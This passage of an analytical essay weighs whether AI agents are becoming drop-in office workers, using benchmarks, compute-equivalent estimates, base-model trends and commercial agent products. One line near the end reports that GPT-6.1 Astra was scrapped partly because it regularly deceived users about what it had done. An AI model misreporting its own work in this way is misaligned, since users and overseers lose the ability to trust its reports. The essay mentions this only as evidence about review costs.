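| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) | 2.3 times |

The judge accepted 43 GPT-5.5 projects and people accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of the judge's 45 acceptances were wrong.

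The adjustment made the judge accept the right number of projects from the earlier systems, but did not ensure that it chose the right ones. A judge that relies on how finished the work looks can get the total right while most work looks unfinished. The appearance of work from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had improved faster than its quality, so many more projects passed the same threshold.

The Center says the error arises because agents are still weak at operating professional software. The judge missed faults such as the fake bathroom picture for much the same reason the worker made them. Changing the threshold within a reasonable range did not remove the error.

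The judge ranked the models much more accurately than it estimated their totals. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. But it put GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 only two projects apart, while people put them five apart. Any high score that an automated grader gives to finished work could be a similar overestimate, especially if its developers calibrated the grader on older models.

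### Epoch AI's own work

Freelance projects come with a complete brief, whereas an employee has to learn the standards and habits of one organisation. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed that people regularly test how well AI does real tasks from their own work. Anson Ho, the researcher who wrote it, tried the agents available in February on his own job at Epoch AI. They failed every task, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

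In October 2026 Epoch AI turned the idea into a regular series, the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the conditions in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new hire would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

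Staff then graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to that point, because the items they meet may be the easier ones. Every piece of work would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

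An average of this kind can rise a long way before the agent saves much time. Suppose a report has 20 requirements and the agent meets 13. A colleague then has seven problems to find and fix. If the agent meets 19, there is only one problem, but the colleague has to read just as much to find it.

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or infer a pattern from examples.

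In a research design task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget too low, so some models used it up on thinking before they gave any answer, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra presented these empty answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher would have suspected the setup and rerun the pilot with a larger budget.

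The mistake with the budget was ordinary, but the interpretation was worse because it made a fault in the method look like a result. A reader who saw only the conclusions would have believed it. Nothing crashed and no test failed, so Astra had no sign that anything was wrong.

In a design task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a graph so full of information that it was hard to read. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart. A written style guide can specify fonts and colours, but the designer's main skill is deciding what to leave out, which the examples show only indirectly.

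Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff partly automate that step in their daily work. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test difficult, but it means that the 65% understates how much of Epoch AI's total work agents can take over. It also means that readers can't treat successive scores as a simple trend.

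In the November round, which Hong reported, the six models that fell short of the employee standard included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch AI's general index. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the test had only eleven tasks with one attempt each and a research organisation is an unusual employer. But the failures are informative, because the graders knew what they needed and had good practical reasons to hand over work that an AI could do.

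### Why GDPval and APEX-Agents give higher scores

Other tests of professional work suggest that agents are much further along. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied their own finished version. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared this version with an AI's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported rates of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

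APEX-Agents, which the expert-recruitment company Mercor published in January 2026, has 480 tasks from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. An agent has to navigate a realistic set of files and office programs. The best model at launch, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24%.

GPT-5.2 took all three tests within a few months of its release, which makes the difference between them easy to see.

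| Test | GPT-5.2's score | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | A client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the professional's |
| APEX-Agents | About 23% | The agent completes the task at the first attempt |
| GDPval | 70.9% | A professional rates the work as good as or better than a colleague's |

Much of the gap comes from the kind of output each test requires. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as the kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. Language models produce documents directly, but making a 3D model or editing a video requires software that agents operate badly. GDPval's tasks also take a professional less time, about seven hours on average, compared with 28.9 in the Remote Labor Index.

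Scores also depend on how fully a task is specified. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham concluded that the tasks in benchmarks of economically valuable work are too self-contained for high scores to indicate that AI could fully automate the work. In a self-contained task, someone has already decided what the job is, collected the right files and written down what the result should look like, which is often a large part of the work. When OpenAI tried shorter GDPval prompts that left out some of the context, its model did worse.

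Brand and Burnham's point also applies to the Remote Labor Index, because Mazeika and colleagues made every project self-contained so that agents could attempt it without asking questions. Specification therefore can't explain why agents score lower on that index than on GDPval, and the type of output probably explains more. Specification does help explain the results at Epoch AI, whose tasks mostly call for text, data and charts, much like GDPval's. Agents failed most often there when they had to decide for themselves what a good result would be.

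GDPval and Epoch AI's rubric also use different standards. GDPval compares an AI's work with a professional's, so the AI can win when the professional's version has faults of its own. Epoch AI's rubric tests whether the work meets all the requirements. A model can therefore beat the professional's version most of the time without ever producing work that a manager would send out unchanged.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that it was a mistake to choose GDPval's occupations by their share of the economy. They expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few valuable fields, since many ordinary tasks are not worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading. This is a sensible way to track the most advanced models, but ordinary work matters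 more for Aschenbrenner's claim, because a drop-in worker is supposed to fill ordinary jobs.

### What a job contains besides tasks

All these tests start after someone has decided what needs doing, but in a job that decision is part of the work. A client who asks for a new bathroom may not know that the pipes rule out the layout they want, and a good architect finds out in conversation before drawing anything. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that depend on such conversations.

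Work also usually goes through several drafts, as when a client objects to the colours in a freelancer's first version and the second version is better. In the Remote Labor Index and the Epoch Automation Reports, a person judges only the finished result, and the agent has no chance to revise it after feedback. The professional's version may have benefited from a client's comments, so the comparison puts the agent at a disadvantage in this respect. Some of the 202 projects that Fable 5 failed might have passed after one round of feedback. A firm that has a person check its agents' drafts would get more out of them than the automation rate suggests.

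Other omissions make the agent look more capable. Each project starts afresh, so the agent doesn't need to have learned anything from the last one. Nobody interrupts with something more urgent. The agent never has to deal with the consequences of a choice it made three months earlier, or explain that choice to a colleague who has to build on it. Because a benchmark has to finish, Mazeika and colleagues left out work whose results take time to appear, but employees do a lot of that work.

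Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work and tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, calls it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). By AGI he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He adds that this definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. He also finds that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe and to put into a rubric.

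The furniture retailer's sales analyst does a mixture of all this. A test could include the monthly report, with the right spreadsheets attached and last month's version as a model. It would probably leave out the day when the warehouse manager mentions that a large order has been cancelled, and the analyst has to decide whether to change the report, whom to tell first, and whether to drop the forecast due the next day.

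## How much came from unhobbling and how much from other advances

Since GPT-4, the developers of the agents that took these tests have trained new base models, spent far more on reinforcement learning, bought large amounts of new training material and written better scaffolding. Aschenbrenner's case holds only if much of the improvement came from small fixes that let models use abilities they already had. Checking this requires a way to compare the effect of a fix with that of a bigger training run, and then a way to tell which changes caused the improvement.

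### Measuring a fix in training compute

The Epoch AI survey that Aschenbrenner cited provides a unit for the comparison. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call it the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as the fix. Calculating it takes four steps:

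1. Train a model with an amount of compute, C, and measure its score on a test.
2. Apply the fix to the model and measure the score again.
3. Find how much compute, C′, a model without the fix would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Google trained its language model PaLM in several sizes, including 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, all on the same 780 billion tokens of text. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the 540-billion model used about 9 times as much compute as the 62-billion one. On a set of school maths word problems, the 62-billion model with chain of thought beat the 540-billion model without it. Chain of thought was therefore worth about a ninefold increase in training compute on that test, close to Aschenbrenner's figure of more than ten.

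This example probably overstates the gain, because the largest PaLM was trained on too little text for its size and so improved less than a well-trained model of that size would have. Davidson and colleagues got much lower estimates for chain of thought when they used data from newer models.

Often no larger model happens to match the improved one, and the missing compute has to come from a trend line. In one maths experiment, about 200 times more training compute raised the score by 20 points. A better way of training the program that picks among candidate answers raised it by 8 points. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the gain is:

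200^(8 ÷ 20) ≈ 8

The exponent is the points gained from the fix divided by the points gained from the extra compute. If extra compute barely raises the test score, the exponent becomes very large and the result means little. For one model with extra training on scientific text and a majority vote over many attempts, this method gives a gain of 1.2 million on competition maths. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high.

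### Why the gains differ by task and do not multiply

The same fix can be worth a great deal on one test and nothing on another.

| Change | Larger gain | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine, translator and other tools | More than 20 on factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates | None on translation |
| Chain of thought | More than 67 on a word puzzle about joining letters | About 9 on school maths, and less on other maths tests |
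| Extra training on cleaned scientific text | More than 67 on competition maths | About 5 on school maths |
| Training on human demonstrations and ratings | More than 3,900 in how often raters preferred the answers | None on many standard language tests |

Unhobbling helps only on tasks where the missing tool or technique was holding the model back. A calculator removes almost all of a model's arithmetic mistakes, which scaling up the model reduces only slowly, so the gain on arithmetic looks enormous. But the calculator doesn't help with questions that need no arithmetic, while extra training compute improves a model a little at nearly everything. So if a technique raises the score on one test as much as 20 times the training compute would, the model still isn't as useful as one trained with that much compute.

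Two fixes may also correct the same mistakes. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test where each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. Chain of thought alone raises the score to 60, and so does choosing the best of many attempts, so each fix is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute. Multiplying the two gains would give a 10,000-fold increase and a score of 80. But if the fixes solve mostly the same problems, using both might raise the score only to 65, which is equivalent to about a 300-fold increase.

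Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining techniques yields much less than the product of their separate gains, though few experiments had measured techniques both separately and together. One that did tested AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind programming system. Its developers added six techniques one after another, and three of them slightly lowered the score. Together, the six improved the score about as much as a sixfold increase in compute.

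Chain of thought helps large models more than small ones, and small models struggled to learn to use tools at all. This supports the idea that a fix releases an ability the base model already has, but it also means that the same fix helps a better base model more.

The measure doesn't work for most agents. A bare language model cannot open a file or click a button, however much compute went into training it, so no value of C′ exists for those tasks. This is why Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for most scaffolds. Of the three ingredients in Aschenbrenner's plan, only longer thinking has a fairly natural equivalent in compute.

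### The numbers behind the essay's claim

The broadest of the three figures Aschenbrenner relied on was the survey's range of 5 to 30 times. Epoch AI's summary of the survey gives 5 to 20 times, at less than 1% of the cost of the original training. The difference between 20 and 30 is small compared with the spread in the table above. Davidson and colleagues also took their numbers from the papers that introduced each technique, whose writers had reason to pick tests that made it look good.

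The figure of over 100 times for human feedback comes from InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters liked the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters as much as those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 135 times as large. The 3,900 estimate also includes training on human demonstrations. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please raters, so rater preference was the measure most likely to show a large gain.

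METR's result is the most relevant because METR held GPT-4's base model fixed while performance on agent tasks rose from 5% to 20% to nearly 40%. Most of that rise came from OpenAI's post-training, which added about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times the compute of GPT-3.5, so the post-training was equivalent to very roughly a tenfold increase in compute, which is within the survey's range.

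However, the 5% starting point may be too low. METR spent only a day or two getting the raw base model to behave as an agent, and more work on the prompt would probably have raised its score. METR also kept some groups of tasks only if an agent running on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one of them, which tends to widen the gap between weak and strong agents.

A June 2025 audit of the essay's forecasts used such results to estimate that unhobbling added about 0.56 OOMs a year, or a factor of 3.6, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.9 OOMs. The auditor assumed that new training methods typically gave a gain of 2 to 5 times and that tools and scaffolding gave another 1 to 3 times, then multiplied the two. Davidson and colleagues warned about this kind of multiplication, and the auditor admitted that it was not rigorous and that the figure was imprecise.

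The audit compared its figure of 0.56 with a forecast of half an OOM a year, which it attributed to Aschenbrenner. He made no such forecast for unhobbling, which he called the "hardest to quantify" of his three sources of progress. In the chapter, he gives half an OOM a year as the rate for growth in computing power and, separately, for gains from more efficient training methods. The match between 0.56 and 0.5 therefore doesn't confirm a forecast about unhobbling.

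Epoch AI's best guess is that software improvements, including post-training, cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. That is one order of magnitude (OOM), which is what Aschenbrenner's half an OOM a year for training methods and a similar amount for unhobbling would add up to. But Epoch's 80% range runs from 2 to 50 times, or 0.3 to 1.7 OOMs, which is wide enough to fit almost any estimate of unhobbling's contribution.

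### What developers bought and trained after GPT-4

Aschenbrenner's view that unhobbling usually takes much less compute than pretraining was clearly true in 2023. InstructGPT's extra training used about 0.3% as much compute as its pretraining, and most of the techniques in the survey used less than 1%.

By July 2025, xAI had trained Grok 4 using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. This is the clearest figure for any leading model, and most developers publish nothing comparable. Epoch AI concluded that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend.

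Developers also pay for training data. Much of it now consists of environments, which are simulated tasks with a built-in checker, such as a question with a known answer about a copy of a sales database. A model can attempt such a task thousands of times and learn from the score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including environments, though no separate figure for environments is public. Surge AI, which supplies such data, has had revenue of over $1 billion.

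Spending on this scale makes it harder to say that training releases an ability the model already had. A model that has practised on ten thousand spreadsheets may be using general skill it learned in pretraining, or it may have learned to work with spreadsheets through the practice itself. The practice also costs far more than the modest engineering Aschenbrenner described, although it requires no new idea.

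Better data has blurred the other categories too. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released nearly six years later. If algorithms had become ten times as efficient each year, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two networks are not very different in design. Epoch AI thinks that much of the progress usually credited to algorithms came from better data, including text written by other models. In an early example of learning from another model, researchers trained a small language model to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability for about 3% of the training compute. A model that learns from a stronger model's answers gains ability it didn't already have, but test scores alone can't show whether an improvement came from this or from unhobbling, which releases ability the model already had.

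### Seven times faster since early 2026

Base models have also improved, and OpenAI published an unusually direct measure of this in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers track progress by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that the many other methods in use are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. This is close to Aschenbrenner's view of unhobbling, though Pachocki emphasizes pretraining and Aschenbrenner emphasizes the harness.

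Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each correct token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, these scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. A later model at about 0.76, or 47%, was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Thinking longer does not lower the score, so log-perplexity measures the base model separately from much of what was added later.

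In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models. The line fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. It fell by roughly 0.08 over the whole slower period, which is about the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At the later rate, the same improvement takes about six months.

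The slow period is good evidence for Aschenbrenner's view. Most of the fall during it seems to have come at the start, with GPT-4, so OpenAI's base models probably improved little on this measure over the next three years. In that time the company went from a chatbot that answered in one pass to GPT-5, which had a time horizon of over two hours. The unhobbling fixes, and the reinforcement learning that went with them, must have produced much of that gain.

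The fast period is evidence that unhobbling was not responsible for all of the progress. OpenAI's strongest results in mathematics and the agents that can finish a week-long task both came after the base models improved sharply. Base models, reinforcement learning and scaffolding improved at the same time in 2026, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

The cause of the change is also disputed. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman has described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the steep line shows one company clearing a backlog by ordinary means, and it would be a mistake to expect the same rate to continue. That would also support the premise that no breakthrough was needed. But OpenAI has not published its methods,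 so an undisclosed discovery remains possible.

General measures of ability did not speed up at the same moment. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A better base model that gains less from long thinking might then score no higher than the old trend predicts. The data come from one company's models and its own code, so they may be less informative about office work than about programming.

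### Holding the base model still

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing models whose base models are equally good. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be on Epoch AI's general index. The 22-point gain is very large compared with the 5 points on that index between o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, which was released seven months later and scored 154.

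Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* makes a similar comparison for models whose parameters anyone can download. When the quality of the base model stays the same, their scores on the index rise an estimated 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. The estimate changes little whether base-model quality is measured on code, web pages or other text.

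This suggests that about half of recent progress in open models would have happened without better base models. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to the leading closed models. The result may also overstate the effect of the fixes alone, because developers can train open models on the output of stronger closed ones.

The timing of the broader trend also supports this. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to those models. But the first acceleration began five months before OpenAI released o1, so something else must have contributed.

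### Whether something basic is still missing

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, makes the strongest case that the necessary discoveries already exist. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a 2025 podcast interview, he names them as the transformer, large-scale pretraining, and reasoning. He expects that people looking back from 2035 will see no new fundamental ideas after these three, only refinements and models that handle more kinds of input.

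McGrew argues mainly from what OpenAI's researchers foresaw after training GPT-3 in 2020. They expected to need more pretraining, more computation while answering, and models that could handle images and eventually operate a computer. They had started work on computer use before several of them left to found Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI both released computer-use products years later, once models could process images well enough.

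McGrew's account also complicates Aschenbrenner's claim that each fix is small. OpenAI began serious work on its reasoning methods in 2021 and released o1 in September 2024. Everyone involved knew that a reasoning model should be able to use tools while it thinks, yet adding this took another six months. McGrew counts reasoning as one of only three fundamental ideas, on a level with the transformer, while Aschenbrenner classed the same advance as a small algorithmic win. If McGrew is right, unhobbling did need a breakthrough, which was nearly complete when Aschenbrenner wrote.

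Dwarkesh Patel thinks models still lack a basic ability, learning on the job. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at contests, but will probably have a worse career than a student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well.

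McGrew and Sutskever disagree mainly about how far training in one area carries over to others. McGrew says work on maths also makes a model better at legal reasoning, and treats intelligence as one general quantity that more compute increases. Sutskever thinks developers choose training environments partly with the tests in mind, so good scores can hide weak general ability.

The evidence so far supports a view between Sutskever's and McGrew's. Training DeepSeek's model on maths and code improved its everyday answers only a little, and most of the improvement came from separate training on general requests. This fits Sutskever's view, as does the gap between recent test scores and the work that Epoch AI's staff would accept. But agents went from tasks of an hour and a half to tasks of a week in about 18 months, with no publicly known new idea on the scale of the transformer, so that progress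 evidently didn't need Sutskever's missing ingredient. McGrew has been right about well-defined tasks, but it is unclear whether refinement alone will also teach models to learn a job.

McGrew predicted that the quick gains from reasoning would run out and that later steps would be much less obvious. He also said pretraining had diminishing returns, because each equal step in ability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous one. According to OpenAI's data for 2026, base models could still improve quickly, at least for a while.

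### An experiment that could prove the claim wrong

Aschenbrenner's idea of "unhobbling" is hard to refute, because a proponent can say that the ability was latent whenever a fix works and that the model is still hobbled whenever it fails. The word could cover any improvement after pretraining, however many resources it took and wherever the ability came from.

A testable version of the claim has to specify the base model and the cost of unhobbling it. For example, it could predict that a model of GPT-4's quality will be able to do most of an office job after extra training that costs no more than a tenth as much as its pretraining. Aschenbrenner allowed for a somewhat better base model, so a failure with GPT-4 itself would not refute his whole argument, but it would show how much the argument depends on that improvement.

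The test would combine old and new base models with old and new methods. The scores below are invented.

| | Methods of 2023 | Methods of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's base model | 30 | 60 |
| A base model of 2026 | 40 | 90 |

In this example, the improvement is 60 points, from 30 to 90. Adding the new methods to the old base model first credits them with 30 points and the better base model with the other 30. Changing the base model first credits it with 10 points and the methods with 50. The methods account for either half or five-sixths of the improvement, depending on the order, because each change makes the other more effective. The question "how much came from unhobbling?" has a single answer only if the two do not interact.

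The top right-hand cell is the one that would test Aschenbrenner's claim, and it needs some care.

- Newer models must not write any of the training examples, or their ability will leak into the old one. This rules out a good deal of the data that developers now use.
- The reinforcement learning should run at several sizes, such as 1%, 10% and 100% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. If the score climbs steeply at 1% and then flattens, the ability was probably there already. If it keeps climbing all the way to 100%, the model is learning a lot that is new.
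- The scaffolding, tools and working memory should be the best of 2026, since these are fixes by anyone's definition. GPT-4 would also need a much longer context window, and lengthening it takes some further training.
- The tests should include projects that clients have paid for and a few weeks of work inside a firm, with software tasks as only one part.

The cost would be modest by the standards of 2026. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, and the largest of the three runs might cost about as much. The environments already exist. Only OpenAI has GPT-4's base model, but another developer could use an openly available one of similar quality.

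Developers have already run parts of the experiment. DeepSeek kept its base model fixed and made it far better at competition maths, though the company was not trying to produce an office worker. OpenAI's o3, which had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, reached a time horizon of an hour and a half using the methods of early 2025. That is much longer than chatbots could manage in 2024, but far short of the weeks of independent work that Aschenbrenner described. No developer has published the result of giving a base model from that period the training and tools of late 2026.

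## Whether a drop-in worker is easier to adopt

An agent that could do most of an office job would have no economic effect until firms used it. Aschenbrenner thought they would adopt it quickly. He expected AI to add only modest value while firms struggled to fit half-finished tools into their work, and then to add much more in a short time, which he called a "sonic boom".

### Why the value might arrive in a jump

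A firm that buys a chatbot has to decide which work to give it, connect it to the right files, train staff and change how work passes between people. Aschenbrenner calls this effort "schlep". In a footnote he imagines a firm remaking a whole workflow for a 25% gain in productivity, and he notes that earlier general-purpose technologies also took a long time to produce gains.

A drop-in worker would take much less effort to adopt than AI tools, because it would take a person's place in work that firms have already arranged around people. If developers finish the worker before most firms have integrated the tools, firms can skip the tools, and many would go from using very little AI to using a great deal in one step. In the online edition of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that he expects this jump, but in the PDF he writes only that it might happen.

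Suppose the furniture retailer spends $80,000 a year on sales analysis. A tool that does a quarter of the work saves $20,000 a year, but integrating it takes $30,000 of staff time, so the tool pays for itself after 18 months. If the retailer expects a much better product within a year, it is better off waiting. An agent that does three-quarters of the work saves $60,000 a year. If setting it up costs $5,000, the agent pays for itself in a month, and the retailer moves straight from no AI to heavy use.

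Even if individual firms adopt agents suddenly, total use would normally climb fairly smoothly, because firms would adopt them at different times. They differ in how much they could save and in how hard their work is to hand over. A boom requires set-up costs to fall to almost nothing for most firms within a year or two. If agents improve only a little with each release, the firms with the easiest work would start first and the others would follow over several years.

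Aschenbrenner's larger forecast does not depend on the boom. He accepts that regulation or social choices could delay AI in fields such as medicine and law, but argues that automating AI research would be enough to bring rapid further progress.

### Products sold as AI workers

Several companies now sell agents that they describe as colleagues or assistants with continuing duties.

| Product | Seller | Works for | What the seller offers |
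|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | OpenAI | One person, or an organisation | An always-on assistant that takes on "ongoing responsibilities" |
| Muse | Meta | One person | A free consumer agent |
| Teammates | Perplexity | One person | Agents for daily work tasks |
| Digital Direct Reports | CollectivIQ | A team or department | Named agents with a fixed role |
| Workspace agents | OpenAI | A team | Shared agents for repeatable work such as reports |
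| Presence | OpenAI | A company | Agents for high-volume work such as customer service |

Dots comes closest to what Aschenbrenner described. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, each dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, learns from feedback, and takes messages in Slack and Teams. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that dots will soon have their own email addresses and that OpenAI is working on live help in meetings. In early December, dots still lacked both of these, which a remote employee has on the first day.

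*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes how the journalist Casey Newton tried a dot on his own office work. The dot turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer about holiday policy. It also helped complete an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton rated it above the other agents he had tried, though his testing was limited. These are tasks a good assistant does for one person, and Newton remained responsible for them.

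CollectivIQ, a Boston company, goes further in presenting its agents as staff. *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles* (Mitchell, 2026) describes agents with first and last names and roles such as project manager, recruiter or software engineer. A project agent can follow progress in Jira, a task-tracking program, then arrange schedules and write updates. There is little evidence from customers so far. CollectivIQ tested the agents at Buyers Edge Platform, whose leaders also founded CollectivIQ. Its other named customer, Mohegan Gaming, is still exploring what the agents could do.

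Meta aims Muse at consumers and plans to earn money by taking a cut of transactions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half. Perplexity's Teammates, which Moon (2026) reported on in November in *Perplexity's 'Teammates' Are The Company's AI Agents For Daily Work Tasks*, are also personal agents. People have taken up such agents quickly, but signing up for a free assistant is different from hiring a worker.

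### Accounts, permissions, instructions and review

A dot can act only through the accounts and services its user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). It can sign in to websites through a password manager, but the user has to approve each purchase (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought recently is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts the refund request only once the user agrees.

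Teams that build a workspace agent have more decisions to make. OpenAI introduced these agents in April in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) as a way to turn a team's knowledge and routines into a shared agent. The team chooses whether the agent works through each user's account or a shared one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* recommends a service account, which belongs to the software rather than a person, with access only to what the agent needs. By default, the agent asks for approval before each change it makes in a connected app, but the team can switch this off or write its own rules. Administrators decide who may create and share agents and which tools those people may use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*.

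For work with higher stakes, OpenAI offers Presence, which customers cannot set up by themselves. OpenAI describes a typical deployment, in which its own engineers, a partner firm or both work with the customer, in six steps:

1. Define the business results, the measures of success and the first workflows.
2. Connect the firm's systems, and write down the policies, the permissions and the cases that the agent must pass to a person.
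3. Complete security, privacy and legal reviews.
4. Run simulations and acceptance tests.
5. Release the agent in stages and monitor the results.
6. Review the evidence and make tested improvements.

OpenAI adds that an agent does not become ready for real use "simply by ingesting documents", although Aschenbrenner had hoped to onboard one in roughly that way. Access to Presence also depends on OpenAI having enough staff to install it, so customers would have to wait if many signed up at once.

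Much of this would be necessary for a person too. A new employee needs accounts, limited permissions and a manager, and a company that opens a call centre spends months on scripts, training and legal checks. But managers usually review an employee's work less closely after a few months, because they learn what to expect. With an agent, hidden errors make it risky to stop checking, and a new model can behave differently from the last one. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done.

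Checking an agent's work can easily cost more than the agent. A subscription that includes Dots costs $20 a month, the same as 20 minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour.

A person can set up a dot quickly but has to keep approving its more consequential actions. A Presence agent can handle many customers without such constant attention, but only after engineers have connected, tested and monitored it. A drop-in worker would have to be quick to set up and work independently, and neither product does both.

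### Revenue against the $100 billion milestone

Aschenbrenner estimated that a large technology company such as Google, Microsoft or Meta would reach a $100 billion run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) from AI in mid-2026. He assumed $10 billion in early 2025 and a doubling every six months, and he called the extrapolation very naive. A tenfold rise takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, so his assumptions imply autumn 2026.

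By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026. Aschenbrenner's $100 billion milestone was for one established company, so two start-ups reaching it together does not strictly meet it. But it does show that he judged the speed of growth well, while most forecasters underestimated it.

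However, the milestone is weak evidence about drop-in workers. To argue that $100 billion was plausible, Aschenbrenner imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paid subscribers buying an AI add-on for $100 a month. That would bring in $140 billion a year from an intermediate tool. In the footnote on schlep, he also thought that the difficulty of integrating such tools might slow revenue until agents became more like colleagues. Revenue arrived roughly on schedule anyway, which is slight evidence against the slow build-up that the sonic boom requires.

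Revenue is also an imperfect measure of value. Customers pay for trials that lead nowhere, and some get much more from a subscription than it costs them. Sellers may charge too little. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year.

The $100 billion is small compared with the wages paid for work that a drop-in worker could take over. Aschenbrenner put the world's white-collar wages at tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the total is $20 trillion, $100 billion is half of one per cent of it.

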